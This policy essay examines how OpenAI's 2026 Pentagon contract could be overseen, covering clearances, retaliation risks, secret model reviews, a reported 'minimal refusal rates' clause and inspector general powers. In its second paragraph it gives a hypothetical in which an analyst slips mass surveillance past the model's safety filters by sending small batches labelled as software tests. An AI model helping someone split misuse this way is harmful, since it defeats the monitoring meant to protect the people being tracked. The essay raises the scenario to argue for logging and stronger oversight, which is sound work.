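OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for certain high-stakes automated decisions. The models stay on cloud servers, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters. Cleared OpenAI engineers assist the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

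Suppose an analyst breaks the contract by using the model to track Americans with location records bought from a data broker. He submits fifty names at a time and describes each batch as a software test. The filters might pass every request, because the pattern appears only over several weeks. Yet Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data, which would leave OpenAI's researchers with few past requests to review.

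If one of the cleared researchers became suspicious anyway, she could discuss the details only with people who had a clearance and a need to know. The federal rules for contractors in the eCFR require the senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats to be eligible for classified information, but the government can agree to exclude some other key managers. Members of a board safety committee might therefore be unable to hear what worried her, and so might METR's staff, whatever access OpenAI had given them. OpenAI could cancel the contract, but it might not be able to tell the public why.

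Cancelling could also hurt the company. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government retaliated against Anthropic for trying to negotiate the terms of its own classified work. It regards the later use of export controls against Anthropic as a threat to other developers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was preparing to stop using the company's models for any classified work. A developer that saw this might hesitate to accuse the Pentagon of breaking an agreement.

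The Pentagon also has a role in regulating these companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models fall under a new federal review. The tests behind that decision may be classified, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that export-control rules have long included public technical thresholds, while the government's methods of assessment remain secret. The government could likewise publish thresholds for AI without revealing how it tests a model's ability to attack computer networks.

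The public has struggled to learn even what the companies agreed to. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and received a version of OpenAI's contract that included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft, but OpenAI may still be right. An overseer with access to the signed contract could quickly check whether it contains the clause.

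The Pentagon's inspector general is probably best placed to provide this oversight. The office has a right to the department's records and can subpoena contractors' documents, and its staff can obtain clearances. A law made permanent in 2016 protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, although *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI. The Secretary of Defense could use his legal power to stop an inquiry, but Congress would have to be told. The office is also vulnerable, since Trump dismissed its head in January 2025.

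For this kind of work, the government precedent applies directly, because the Pentagon's overseers already have the right to oversee it. They may lack the technical knowledge to use that right, and embedded assessors could help if the government gave them security clearance. Both groups would still need records. If the Pentagon and OpenAI had kept no logs, an inspector who arrived in June could not reconstruct what the analyst had asked the model to do in March. Forethought proposes that the law require detailed logs of the government's AI use, and that software flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee.
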